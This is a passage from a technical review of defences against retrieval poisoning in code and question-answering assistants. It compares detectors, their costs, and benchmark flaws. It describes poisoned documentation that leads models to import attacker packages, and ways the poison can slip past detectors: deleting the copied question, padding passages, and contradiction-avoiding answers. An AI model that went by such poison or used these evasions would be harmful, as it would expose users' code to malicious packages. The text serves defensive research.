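The code written from poisoned documents looked ordinary apart from the package name. Ye and colleagues ran three standard checking tools on code that DeepSeek-v3 wrote from poisoned and from clean documents. Across three libraries, they found no statistically significant differences in security issues, code quality or style errors after correcting for multiple tests. For matplotlib, for example, Bandit, which looks for security weaknesses in Python, found an average of 0.10 issues per response with poisoned documents and 0.13 with clean ones. We should expect this, since importing an unfamiliar package is not the kind of coding weakness these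 tools look for.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that deliberate attacks on retrieval-augmented generation in general often produced outputs with lower perplexity than clean ones. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the words it writes, so a filter that looks for uncertainty would let these outputs through.

Ren and colleagues propose examining the model's attention instead, the weight it gives each retrieved document while it writes. When no document is poisoned, the weight is spread out, but under attack it concentrates on the poisoned documents. Entropy measures this spread. Ten documents with equal weight have an entropy of 3.3 bits, but if one takes 91% of the weight and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.7 bits. Their detector, D-SCAN, can flag an attack even when the final answer is unaffected, which inspecting the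 answer cannot do.

It is unclear how well this would work for code. A clean page that answers the request exactly might also draw most of the attention, and seven poisoned pages with the same recommendation could spread the attention among them. The method also needs the attention weights, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

### Does retrieving more documents hide the poison?

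Ye and colleagues also blamed the number of documents to inspect. They varied the retrieval depth in a separate test but measured only the attack's success, not the detector's. The figures below are averages over the 12 Python package names in that test, weighted equally.

| Retrieval depth | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 60% | 26% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 60% | 17% |
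| 20 | 11.4 | 57% | 21% |

As with matplotlib alone, a deeper search hardly changed the poisoned share, but it did make inspection harder. Retrieving 20 documents instead of 5 quadruples the reading and raises the number of clean documents, each of which could cause a false alarm, from about two to almost nine.

The success rates don't support any trend, because it is unclear which model wrote the code. At a depth of ten, 11 of the 12 rates match the main results for DeepSeek-v3. If the rates at the other two depths come from GPT-4o-mini, as labelled, the test compares different models at different depths. Some rates are also based on only a few questions. For the *requests* library, the rate goes from 37.5% to zero to 12.5%, which looks like three, zero and one success out of eight.

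### What the trial leaves out

Ye and colleagues report no false-positive rate. This is the most serious gap, because false alarms can easily outnumber real ones in ordinary use. A detector that flagged everything would catch every attack, so we can't tell whether the better result for complete prompts came from distinguishing attacks from safe inputs more accurately or just from flagging more inputs.

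They also tried only one detector, DeepSeek-v3, which was an awkward choice because it was one of the models the attack fooled. When it wrote the code, it imported a package called malware_seaborn in 53% of test requests. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek-v3 was a poor inspector, because a model may recognise a bad name when asked to look for one and still use it when asked for a chart. But a defender would want a second model tested, preferably a current one.

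High cost is one of the trial's main conclusions, yet Ye and colleagues report no running times, token counts or prices for it.

The researchers considered some alternatives without testing them. They worry that an allowlist of approved packages would entrench the popular ones. They reject a ban on recommendations in comments because honest documentation also recommends libraries for their security and reliability. They also reject filtering out nonsensical strings because such strings are common in code manuals. This last objection would be easy to test by running a filter over clean documentation and counting the false positives.

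*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) covers a related filter for attacks in which poisoned data gives the retriever a hidden preference for the attacker's code. The filter builds a simple statistical model of short token sequences in code, picks out tokens that appear in unusual patterns, and removes every sample that contains one. The paper also covers two methods that examine the retriever's internal representation of each sample. Activation clustering sorts these representations into groups in the hope that the poisoned samples end up together. The spectral method finds the main directions in which the representations vary and flags samples that lie unusually far out along them.

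When the attacker injected only ten poisoned samples, all the attacks in the comparison were effectively undetectable. Rarity probably mattered here, as it does for other methods that need a pattern across samples. But it doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-v3, which could read each tutorial and judge it alone.

### A test on secure-coding rules

*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of false alarms, which the package trial lacks. The team, at Tampere University in Finland, built a small assistant that answers questions about secure coding, such as how to store passwords. It retrieves from 40 short rules, which the researchers paraphrased from two public catalogues of software weaknesses.

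They altered 12 of the rules (30%) in one of four ways: adding an instruction presented as a correction, adding a statement that contradicts the rule, weakening the rule with misleading qualifiers, or changing a name or value in it. A further run mixed all four. The published percentages imply 80 samples per run, with 40 questions asked against the clean rules and the same 40 against the altered collection. The assistant retrieved five rules each time, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

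The detector works partly before the answer and partly after it. Before the answer, it looks for phrases typical of injected instructions, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and documents whose embeddings lie far from the rest. After the answer, a small language model checks how well the retrieved documents support what the assistant wrote. The detector combines the results into a trust score:

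T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P).

F is the support for the answer, C is the agreement between documents, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning, all between 0 and 1. The detector flags a sample if T is below 0.5.

Under this formula, even a P of 1 can lower the score by only 0.25, so good values of F and C can outweigh a strong suspicion. Giri and colleagues therefore reduce T by up to 40% whenever P is above 0.7. In their example, P is 0.9 and T starts at 0.59, which would pass. The correction multiplies T by 0.73, lowering it to 0.43, which triggers a flag.

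F may be a poor indicator of poisoning. It can rise when the assistant faithfully repeats a poisoned rule, because that rule supports the answer. In a separate test on general questions, F alone caught none of 15 poisoned samples. P alone caught eight, with two false alarms, and the full score caught six, with no false alarms. F also depends on how the answer is worded. When Qwen 3.5 35B replaced Llama in a similar test, its more hedged answers lowered F, and the detector flagged 21 to 23 of 85 clean samples.

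The table shows the results for the coding rules, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Alteration | Poisoned samples flagged, of 12 | Clean samples flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 12 (100%) | 2 |
| Added contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle weakening | 0 | 0 |
| Changed name or value | 7 (58%) | 17 |
| Mixture | 1 (8.3%) | 0 |

The detector scored perfectly on injected instructions, but it has explicit rules for such phrases and the researchers generated the instructions from fixed patterns, so an attacker who words the instruction differently might get past it. The zero scores matter more for code assistants. A rule that presents an insecure practice as acceptable contains no strange wording, and the detector has no independent knowledge of security to check it against. The poison that Gadey and colleagues used, insecure functions with comments describing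 them as secure, is closer to such a rule than to an injected instruction.

The detector caught changed names and values more easily than in the test on general questions, where it found none of 15. Giri and colleagues think this is because changing an identifier in a technical rule makes the rule inconsistent with the others. But the detector also flagged 17 clean samples, a quarter of the total, so only seven of its 24 flags were on samples labelled poisoned.

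### How far to trust these numbers

Giri and colleagues label a sample poisoned if they altered the rule that matches its question, whether or not the assistant retrieved that rule. If the search missed the rule, the poison never reached the detector, but the sample still counts as a missed detection. They therefore describe their recall as a lower bound.

This probably explains few of the misses on the coding rules. The detector flagged all 12 samples with injected instructions, so the search had presumably delivered those rules. The other alterations to the same short texts were about as small, so they probably did not make the rules much harder to find. The zeros for contradiction and weakening are therefore likely to be cases where the detector saw the altered rules and missed the changes.

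The labels can also be wrong in the other direction, because a question whose own rule is intact counts as clean even if the search returns altered rules alongside it. Each run had 28 questions labelled clean, and for each one the search returned five rules from a collection of 40, of which 12 were altered. If the search found the intact rule and the other four were random, about 79% of these questions would have received at least one altered rule. Some of the 17 false alarms may therefore have been correct warnings about another retrieved rule. Giri and colleagues regard such flags as correct from a security point of view, though they lower precision.

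By the same reasoning, the results for contradictions and weakened rules look worse. The detector flagged nothing in those runs, although most of the prompts built from the altered collection probably contained poison.

The samples are very small. With the method Giri and colleagues use for their other results, the 95% confidence interval is 76% to 100% for 12 detections out of 12, 0% to 24% for none out of 12, and about 1% to 35% for the single detection in the mixed run.

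The mixed result of 8.3%, or one detection in 12 rules, is also lower than the other results would predict. If the four alterations were equally common, about three of the rules would have contained injected instructions, which the detector caught every time in the separate run. It should also have caught some changed names, for an expected total of between four and five detections. The random assignment may have produced few injected instructions, since with equal chances one or none would occur about 16% of the time. The mixed result is therefore a poor estimate of how the detector would perform against a varied attack.

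Giri and colleagues did not measure whether the poisoned rules led the assistant to give unsafe advice or write insecure code. They tested prose rules, not the example functions or library tutorials that a code assistant usually retrieves.

Giri and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that invite common misconceptions, to test whether the number of retrieved documents affects detection. They mixed the four kinds of alteration. The detector caught six of 15 poisoned samples (40%) when the system retrieved three documents, and 40% again when it retrieved five. It raised no false alarms in either case. They conclude that the number of documents doesn't affect detection, because the alterations the detector missed leave no trace in the text however many documents surround them.

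That reason is convincing for the missed alterations, and it counts against the idea that detectors fail mainly because there is too much to read. But adding two documents is a weak test of depth, and the 40% figure has a confidence interval of 20% to 64%.

A single poisoned document should also become harder to detect as the assistant retrieves more documents, if the software follows the published formula. Under that formula, P for the whole set is an average of the documents' individual scores, weighted by their relevance to the question. If all the documents are equally relevant and the detector scores one at 1 and the rest at 0, P is 0.2 for a set of five documents and 0.02 for a set of fifty. Yet Giri and colleagues report an average P of about 0.99 for samples with injected instructions. One high-scoring document could not produce that under the formula, even if it were three times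 as relevant as each of the others. Either the neighbouring documents also received high scores or the software combines the scores in some other way.

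## What does it cost to inspect everything that is retrieved?

Inspecting ten short documents for one request takes little compute, even with a language model. Inspection takes a lot of compute when a method runs a model on every pair of documents, generates a separate answer from each document, or repeats the whole inspection at every step of an agent's task.

### Counting the checks

A detector that judges the k retrieved documents one at a time makes k checks per request. A detector that compares every document with every other makes k(k − 1)/2 checks, one for each pair. Inspecting the complete prompt takes a single check, which gets longer as k grows. Inspecting at ingestion takes N checks at the start, one for each document in the corpus, and one more whenever a document is added or changed.

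Gadey and colleagues' collection held 12,138 documents, including the poisoned ones. At a retrieval depth of 10, inspecting the whole collection at ingestion takes as many checks as inspecting the results of about 1,214 requests (12,138/10). An assistant that handles 200 requests a day would reach that number in six days. If 500 documents also change every day, the scan takes about eight days to pay off, because 500 of the 2,000 checks it saves each day go on the changed documents. In general, with R requests and d changed documents a day, it pays off after

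N / (kR − d)

days. It never does if d is at least as large as kR, which could happen to a small team that indexes a huge, fast-moving collection and rarely searches it.

This calculation assumes that the system inspects a document every time a search returns it. If the system stores each verdict, it inspects a document only on first retrieval. It then never makes more checks than a scan at ingestion would have, and usually makes far fewer, because many documents in a large index are never retrieved. The drawback is that whoever triggers a document's first check has to wait for it. The system should also store each verdict under a fingerprint of the exact text that the model receives, because an attacker can change a page after it has passed.

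A detector's verdict can be stored and reused only if it depends on the document alone. A detector that looks for contradictions among ten retrieved documents has to run again whenever the set changes. Some verdicts also go out of date while the document stays the same. For example, if a document names an unregistered package, the system needs to look up the name again from time to time, in case the attacker has since uploaded the package.

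### What a language-model judge would charge

The table assumes that a language model judges the documents, that each document has 1,024 tokens (the segment length that Ye and colleagues used), and that the judge's instructions add 200 tokens per check. It uses a round price of $1 per million input tokens, which is easy to scale to any model's price. The calculation ignores the judge's output because it is only a word or two.

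| Retrieval depth | Each document separately | Every pair | Complete prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 checks, $0.012 | 45 checks, $0.10 | 1 check, $0.010 |
| 20 | 20 checks, $0.024 | 190 checks, $0.43 | 1 check, $0.021 |
| 50 | 50 checks, $0.061 | 1,225 checks, $2.75 | 1 check, $0.051 |

At the same price and document length, scanning all 12,138 documents at ingestion would cost about $15.

It is more useful to compare the cost of checking with the cost of writing the code. The coding model has to read the same ten documents anyway, which takes 10,240 tokens. Checking them separately takes 12,240 tokens, because each check repeats the instructions. If the judge costs a tenth as much per token as the coding model, the checks add about 12% to the cost of reading the documents. They add a smaller percentage to the total bill, which also includes the conversation and the generated code.

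The checks would cost more if the judge reasoned at length before each verdict. With 500 tokens of reasoning per document, at an assumed $5 per million output tokens, checking 10 retrieved documents separately would cost 3.7 cents per request instead of 1.2.

Inspecting the whole prompt can cost much more with an agent, because each new prompt usually includes the conversation so far. If an agent retrieves 50 documents one after another and the judge reads the whole prompt each time, the judge reads the first document 50 times. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 document readings, which cost about $1.30. Checking each document once, when it arrives, takes 50 readings and costs 6 cents.

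A compromise is to give the judge only the new document and the user's request. The judge could still compare the document with the request, but not with the other documents.

Claude Code already does a similar amount of extra processing when it uses a small model to extract answers from web pages, though that model doesn't check for attacks.

### From under a millisecond to seven seconds

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, timed ten defences on one desktop processor, without a graphics card. Each defence examined ten retrieved documents per request. Three of the defences are the same learned scorer with different decision thresholds.

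| Defence | What it examines | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| DRS | Whether a document's embedding is unusual in directions where clean ones barely vary | 0.37 ms |
| Duplicate filter | Exact copies and very similar embeddings | 0.42 ms |
| Learned scorer (three thresholds) | Length, wording, overlap with the request, and embeddings | 6.3, 11.9 and 12.2 ms |
| RAGDefender | Clusters, shared terms and the most similar pairs | 19 ms |
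| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of embeddings | 125 ms |
| RAGuard | How predictable each half of a document is, and its similarity to the request | 487 ms |
| Perplexity filter | How predictable each document is | 503 ms |
| Contradiction graph | Which documents contradict each other | 7,258 ms |

The times differ mainly because only some methods run a language model over the text. DRS and the duplicate filter do simple arithmetic on embeddings, which an embedding retriever already needs. RAGuard and the perplexity filter run GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, over all ten documents, which takes the perplexity filter about 50 milliseconds per document. The contradiction graph runs a model on 45 pairs of texts in 7.3 seconds, or about 160 milliseconds per pair.

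The number of comparisons is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how long inspection takes. The duplicate filter also looks for documents that resemble each other, but comparing two lists of 384 numbers takes almost no time.

Small differences in the table mean little. Changing the learned scorer's threshold shouldn't double its running time, so the gap between 6 and 12 milliseconds probably comes from the surrounding software.

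Some of this work can be done before a request arrives. A document's perplexity under GPT-2 does not depend on what the user asks, so an operator could compute it at ingestion and store it. At 50 milliseconds each, 12,138 documents of similar length would take the same processor about ten minutes.

Inspection can take longer than seven seconds. Kumar and Sahaym left out several more demanding systems, including TRIS, which takes 16 to 19 seconds per request according to its developers. Others generate an answer from each document or need more computing power than a processor alone provides.

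### Does the cost grow linearly?

The detector that Giri and colleagues tried on secure-coding rules was even slower. It added about 14.7 seconds per sample at a retrieval depth of five, an overhead they put at roughly 17 times the baseline. Most of that time was spent on natural language inference, in which a model reads two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The detector ran this model up to 20 times per sample, also without a graphics card.

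Giri and colleagues state that the added cost grows linearly with retrieval depth, but their description of the detector implies otherwise. The detector compares the two halves of each document, which takes k passes through the inference model. It compares each document with the finished answer, which takes another k. It also compares every pair of documents. At a depth of five this makes 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 passes, exactly the maximum that they report. The general formula is

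k + k + k(k − 1)/2 = k(k + 3)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of k.

They don't publish this breakdown, so it is an inference from their description. They do say that reducing the depth from five to three roughly halves the computation needed to run the model, which supports the inference. The formula gives nine passes at a depth of three, which is 45% of the 20 passes at a depth of five, whereas linear growth would give 60%.

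The difference is small at a depth of five and large for an agent. The estimates below assume that every pass takes as long as it did in the experiment.

| Retrieval depth | Passes | Estimated time | Time if growth were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 65 | 48 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 230 | 2.8 minutes | 1 minute |
| 50 | 1,325 | 16 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

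Real documentation would probably take longer to inspect, because the documents in Giri and colleagues' benchmark tests had only about 20 to 40 words. They expect a graphics card to bring the evaluation below two seconds at their depth, but they haven't measured this. For now they recommend the detector for code review and automated testing, where nobody is waiting for an immediate response.

### Finding the largest group that agrees

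The contradiction graph in Kumar and Sahaym's comparison is their version of a method from *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for web search.

1. The language model answers the request k times, each time from a single document. The system discards documents that yield "I don't know".
2. An inference model compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 50%, the system draws a line between the two documents.
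3. The system finds the largest group of documents with no line between any two of them. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers the request once more, using only that group.

In Shen and colleagues' example with five documents, the largest groups are documents 1, 2 and 3, and documents 1, 2 and 5. The system keeps 1, 2 and 3.

The third step tries every possible group of documents, which is practical only when few are retrieved. Ten documents form 1,024 groups and twenty form about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds, but fifty form about 10^15. For large searches, Shen and colleagues therefore draw 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring highly ranked ones, and generate an answer from each sample. They then look for the largest consistent group among the 20 answers, which takes at most 190 comparisons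 instead of the 1,225 needed for fifty documents.

They timed both versions on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. The table shows median times in seconds over 100 questions.

| Depth | Model | No defence | With defence | Preliminary answers | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Mistral 7B | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
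| 50 | Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 50 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

With Mistral at a depth of 10, the defence adds 0.44 seconds per search. An agent that searched 20 times during a task would wait about nine seconds longer. At the 14.7 seconds per search that Giri and colleagues measured, the added wait would be almost five minutes.

The pairwise comparisons took 0.03 seconds here, about 240 times less than Kumar and Sahaym needed for the whole contradiction graph. The graphics card must explain much of the difference, but Kumar and Sahaym also seem to have compared the documents themselves, while Shen and colleagues compared short answers. A quadratic number of comparisons is therefore practical at a depth of 10 if each comparison is short and the hardware is fast.

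For code, the preliminary answers would be the larger problem, because the model would have to write ten programs before the final one. Each program can take hundreds of tokens, while an answer to a factual question may take only a few words. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for this stage, but warn that subtler attacks might then get through.

The extra time does make question answering more resistant to attack. Without a defence, Mistral answered 64% of a set of news questions correctly, and a prompt injection in the last of ten documents reduced this to 12%. With the defence, its accuracy was 70% without an attack and 60% under attack.

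However, the method needs most of the documents to be clean. Shen and colleagues' main guarantee covers attacks on at most a fifth of the documents, and it requires the inference model to make few errors. In the malicious-package experiments of Ye and colleagues, more than half of the ten documents were poisoned on average. If the poisoned documents agreed, they would form the largest group and the method would keep them.

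The sampling version also often fails to remove poisoned documents that rank highly. When the poisoned document ranked first of 50, it stayed in the final selection for 61% of questions, compared with 12% when it ranked 25th and 1% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues then tried an attack designed to avoid contradictions by making the model answer "A or B", where A was correct. With this attack, the top-ranked poisoned document stayed in the final selection for 72% of questions. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose the correct answer from the pair.

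Insecure code might avoid contradictions even if the attacker makes no effort to avoid them, because a safe and an unsafe function for the same task both do what the user asked. Checking for contradictions is better suited to package recommendations, but it is uncertain whether a model trained to compare sentences would classify a program that imports matplotlib_safe as contradicting one that imports matplotlib.

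### Using what the model computes anyway

Some detectors avoid extra reading by examining the model's internal calculations while it answers. *RevPRAG* (2024) trains a classifier on activations, the intermediate values computed in a model's layers, to recognise the patterns that accompany poisoned answers. With Llama 3 8B as the answering model, the detector's reported inference time is about 0.002 seconds per sample.

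That figure almost certainly covers only the classifier. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, took 0.17 seconds to answer a question from ten documents in Shen and colleagues' test. If the two measurements are roughly comparable, the classifier adds about 1% to the time the assistant already spends answering. Training the classifier is also quick once somebody has collected labelled examples. One pass through 1,000 of them took 19 to 24 seconds.

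D-SCAN, Ren and colleagues' attention-based detector, works in a similar way. For each document, it adds up the attention weights between the answer's tokens and the document's tokens, then divides the total by the document's length so that a long page doesn't score highly just for being long. A linear classifier makes the decision using a weighted sum of such measurements.

Ren and colleagues say the overhead is low but give no running times. Their main results also took more computation than the classifier alone, because they generated ten answers for every question. D-SCAN's AUROC on three sets of questions was 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 with ten answers, and 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88 with one. A code assistant would presumably have to accept the lower figures, since writing every program ten times would take far more computation than having a judge read the documents.

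Reading attention weights may also slow generation down, because much of the software that makes language models fast avoids storing them.

Neither detector can produce a result until the model has started to write, but the assistant can hold the code back until the result arrives. Access to the model is a bigger obstacle. A company that uses a closed model through an API would have to run a second, open model on the same documents and pay for that generation too. It would then be measuring how the poison affects the second model, which may differ from how it affects the first.

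### Cheap checks first

A defender can also run a cheap detector on every retrieved document and send only the suspicious ones to a language-model judge. At its lower threshold, the hypothetical detector described earlier flags 91% of poisoned documents and 15% of clean ones. If nearly all retrieved documents are clean, the judge processes about 1.5 documents per request instead of 10, and its cost per request falls from 1.2 cents to about 0.2 cents.

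This arrangement also reduces false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean documents and its errors are independent of the first detector's, only 0.15% of clean documents end up flagged (15% of 1%). That is close to the 0.1% needed to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% when an agent reads 50 documents.

But the judge never receives the 9% of poisoned documents that the first detector missed. If it recognises 90% of the rest, the combined recall is 82%. The loss would be greater for poison that looks ordinary. A well-written tutorial that imports matplotlib_safe may have normal length and perplexity, so a first check based on those features would pass it. For package recommendations, it would make more sense to extract the imported names and send the judge any document with an unfamiliar one. This takes little computing, but it would miss insecure functions that use familiar libraries.

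Kumar and Sahaym set out a standard way to decide when a closer check is worth doing. If a document is poisoned with probability p, and passing a poisoned document costs 20 while blocking a clean one costs 1, then passing the document has an expected cost of 20p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Without a closer check, blocking therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A closer check that costs 0.1 and is always right has the lowest expected cost of the three options when p is between 0.5% and 90%.

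The range is so wide because a miss does so much harm, and its width supports sending even mildly suspicious documents to the judge. But the rule requires accurate probabilities, and Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that their scorer didn't provide them, because the share of poisoned documents differed between their calibration and test data.

If a person has to make the closer check, their time costs more than the computing. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests a day at a retrieval depth of 10, and a language-model judge reads all 10,000 documents, which costs about $12 at the price used above. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, someone has to clear about 100 false alarms a day, which takes more than three hours at two minutes each. Halving the false-positive rate would save about 100 minutes of work a day, while halving the judge's price would save $6. Storing verdicts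 would also reduce the work, because a reviewer would need to clear each version of a page only once.

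## Do published detection rates hold outside their benchmarks?

Published detection rates often fall sharply on poison that differs from the benchmark's. Researchers usually test detectors on poison written to a fixed recipe, which can leave marks that a real attacker could omit. A detector that relies on those marks scores well on the benchmark but may catch little elsewhere. Kumar and Sahaym tested this by removing one mark at a time while keeping the poison's false claim.

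### The question inside the poison

Much of this research reuses PoisonedRAG, an attack on question answering that plants five passages for each target question. Its published code puts the exact question at the start of each passage, which helps the search find it. Clean documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a very simple detector can look for it. On PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches answered from Wikipedia, this detector caught every poisoned passage and flagged 2.5% of the clean documents.

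Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from those passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them for their target question, down from 99%, so the attack remained practical.

| Detector | Poison missed, question present | Poison missed, question removed | Clean documents flagged, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for the exact question | 0% | 88% | 2% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6% |
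| Learned scorer | 1.5% | 12% | 1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17% | 12% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| Duplicate filter | 68% | 99% | 1% |
| DRS | 85% | 93% | 16% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The filter measures a document's similarity to the request and the difference in predictability between the document's two halves, and flags the document if either value is outside the range that covers nearly all clean documents. A copied question probably affects both measurements, because it raises the similarity and makes the front half unlike the back.

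TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because they look for passages that resemble each other, and five passages with the same false answer are still similar. That similarity comes from how the attack was constructed, so these results are little evidence of how well either defense would detect a lone poisoned document.

The question also changes what the search returns. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five results of another retriever, poisoned documents took an average of 4.8 of the five places with the question present and 2.4 without it. TrustRAG removed 99% of the retrieved poison with the question present and 85% without it. But much of that 99% came from discarding all five results, which TrustRAG did for 84 of the 100 questions when the question was present.

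### Poison that is too short

In a collection of medical abstracts, a detector that only counted words made no errors, because the poisoned passages had about 40 words each, fewer than almost any clean document.

Kumar and Sahaym padded these passages to the length of the clean documents with real medical sentences. Because this changes the content as well as the length, they also tried the same sentences with their words shuffled, which keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the meaning. The retriever still returned 96% of the passages with shuffled filler. TrustRAG's first stage had missed none of the short passages, but it missed 83% of those with shuffled filler and 78% of those with real sentences. The filler probably made the five passages for each question look less alike.

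Padding with real sentences raised RAGuard's miss rate from zero to 52%. When the words in the padding were shuffled, the rate returned to zero because scrambled text is conspicuously unpredictable, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. This distinction matters less to a defender, because an attacker would choose readable padding anyway.

The feature that most affects the learned scorer varies between collections. In financial documents, deleting the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 42 percentage points, while padding raised it by only one. In the medical collection, deleting the question raised the miss rate by one point and padding raised it by 98. A researcher who tried only one of these changes could wrongly conclude that the scorer was responding to the content.

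### A good ranking with a bad threshold

At the threshold it used, the learned scorer missed 98.6% of the medical poison padded with shuffled words, and the share of planted passages that reached the model rose from zero to 94%. The scorer's AUROC on this poison was 0.953, coincidentally the same as RAGuard's on Natural Questions, so reporting AUROC alone would have made the result look strong.

Both figures can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose clean documents score around 0.001, padded poisoned documents score around 0.02, and the threshold is 0.5. The poisoned documents almost always score higher than the clean ones, so AUROC is close to 1. But no document reaches 0.5, so the detector flags nothing.

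In training, the scorer had learned to treat short documents as poisoned, so padding the poisoned documents removed the main signal it relied on. The other features still placed most poisoned documents above most clean ones, but far below the detection threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym removed document length from the scorer's inputs, its miss rate on the padded documents fell from about 99% to 3%. A different type of model, trained on all the original inputs, missed none of them. The inputs therefore contained enough information to detect the poison, but the scorer's probabilities were badly calibrated.

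A defender can repair this kind of failure by moving the threshold. When the threshold was lowered until the scorer flagged 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1% of the poisoned ones. Setting the threshold this way requires only clean documents, not examples of the new attack.

Even with the repair, nearly a third of the poison gets through, and a false-positive rate of 5% per document means frequent false alarms. The repair may also work less well in practice. Kumar and Sahaym tried setting a minimum threshold from the clean results of other questions, this time on poison padded with real sentences. The miss rate fell only from 98% to 75%, and the false-positive rate rose by 1.5 percentage points.

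Removing both the question and the length difference from the medical poison lowered the scorer's AUROC to 0.50. At that level, the detector flags clean and poisoned documents at about the same rate whatever the threshold, so catching 90% of the poison means discarding about 90% of the clean documents too. However, the retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages in that test, so many of the attacks would have failed before reaching a detector.

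A more worrying test, again with matched lengths, used copies of real documents in which only the target fact had been changed. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned 86% of these copies, and the scorer's AUROC was 0.52. A good function made insecure by removing one check is a similar kind of document.

To distinguish these failures, a reader needs the AUROC and the miss and false-positive rates at the threshold in use. A high AUROC with a high miss rate suggests a badly placed threshold. An AUROC near 0.5 means the detector ranks inputs little better than chance, so moving the threshold would not help.

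### The poison in 21 published tests

Kumar and Sahaym also checked how 21 published evaluations of defences built their poison. They confirmed that eight used poison containing the target question. Another five used poison with a different obvious mark, either an unusual length or text repeated several times. Two used poison with none of these marks, and the published material on the remaining six was not detailed enough to tell.

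Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the operating point, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. Three tried removing the question but reported only how often the attack succeeded at one fixed threshold.

The survey covers several defences from earlier sections.

| Defence | Mark in the test poison | False-positive rate at the operating point |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Target question | No |
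| SeCon-RAG | Target question | No |
| RAGDefender | Target question | Partial |
| ReliabilityRAG | False text repeated 3 to 10 times | No |
| D-SCAN | 119–162 words, against 100 for clean passages | No |
| RevPRAG | Unclear | Yes |
| RAGuard | Unclear | Yes |

For TrustRAG, the paper says that its default test removes the question, but the released code leaves it in.

Word count alone separated the poisoned passages in D-SCAN's evaluation from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN achieved, although the two figures may not be based on the same units. D-SCAN evidently did not make full use of the length difference, perhaps because it corrects for document length. But because word count alone does so well on this test, a high score is weak evidence that a more complicated detector is useful.

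Kumar and Sahaym's own evidence has limits. Their paper is a preprint that covers four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 test questions each. It uses one main retriever and does not cover code. In three of the collections, they generated the poison from templates. They re-implemented the seven published defences and ran the original software for only two, TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Re-implementation can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, DRS appeared to block most clean documents because they had calibrated it on too few. They also withdrew all the results of a previous version, which a conference had rejected.

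Their two marks also cannot predict how a particular detector will perform. The predicted direction was wrong for 40 of the 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. The test on Natural Questions is the most convincing part, because it uses the original attack's passages and changes only one thing. The exact 76% miss rate for RAGuard still depends on how faithful the re-implementation is.

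### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Detectors did even worse in a larger comparison. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences on question answering, with five retrieved documents per question. Two of the defences, a perplexity filter and a check on the size of a document's embedding, were pure detectors.

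Seven of the attacks are designed to make the model give a particular false answer. The table shows the range of their success rates on Natural Questions when GPT-4o-mini generates the answers.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51–97% |
| Perplexity filter | 50–98% |
| Embedding-size check | 50–97% |
| RobustRAG | 23–31% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% |

The detectors made almost no difference. RobustRAG, which answers from each document separately and then combines the answers, did better, and TrustRAG stopped nearly all the attacks.

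However, the conditions suited TrustRAG because there were usually several similar poisoned passages to find. The reported retrieval scores imply that about four to five of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. If TrustRAG removed most or all of the poisoned passages, the model must often have answered from memory. It answered 68% to 72% of the questions correctly under attack, compared with 82% for the undefended system without an attack.

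A model's memory can be good enough for facts from Wikipedia, but it would help a code assistant much less with a private library or a recent release.

Zhang and colleagues also added correct documents to the collections. The success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% with five extra correct documents per question, and to 3% with 30. The success rate of the most resilient attack fell from 88% to 50% with five, and to 20% with 30. Adding correct documentation might protect an assistant even without a detector.

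But the researchers put the exact target question in front of the added clean documents, just as the attackers had done with the poisoned ones, so both had the same advantage in the search. Ordinary documentation wouldn't have that advantage, so the benefit is probably smaller outside the benchmark.

### What an attack success rate can conceal

A defence can lower the attack success rate by refusing to answer. It can also change many individual answers while leaving the rate unchanged. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) therefore compares answers to the same question with clean and poisoned search results, each with and without a defence.

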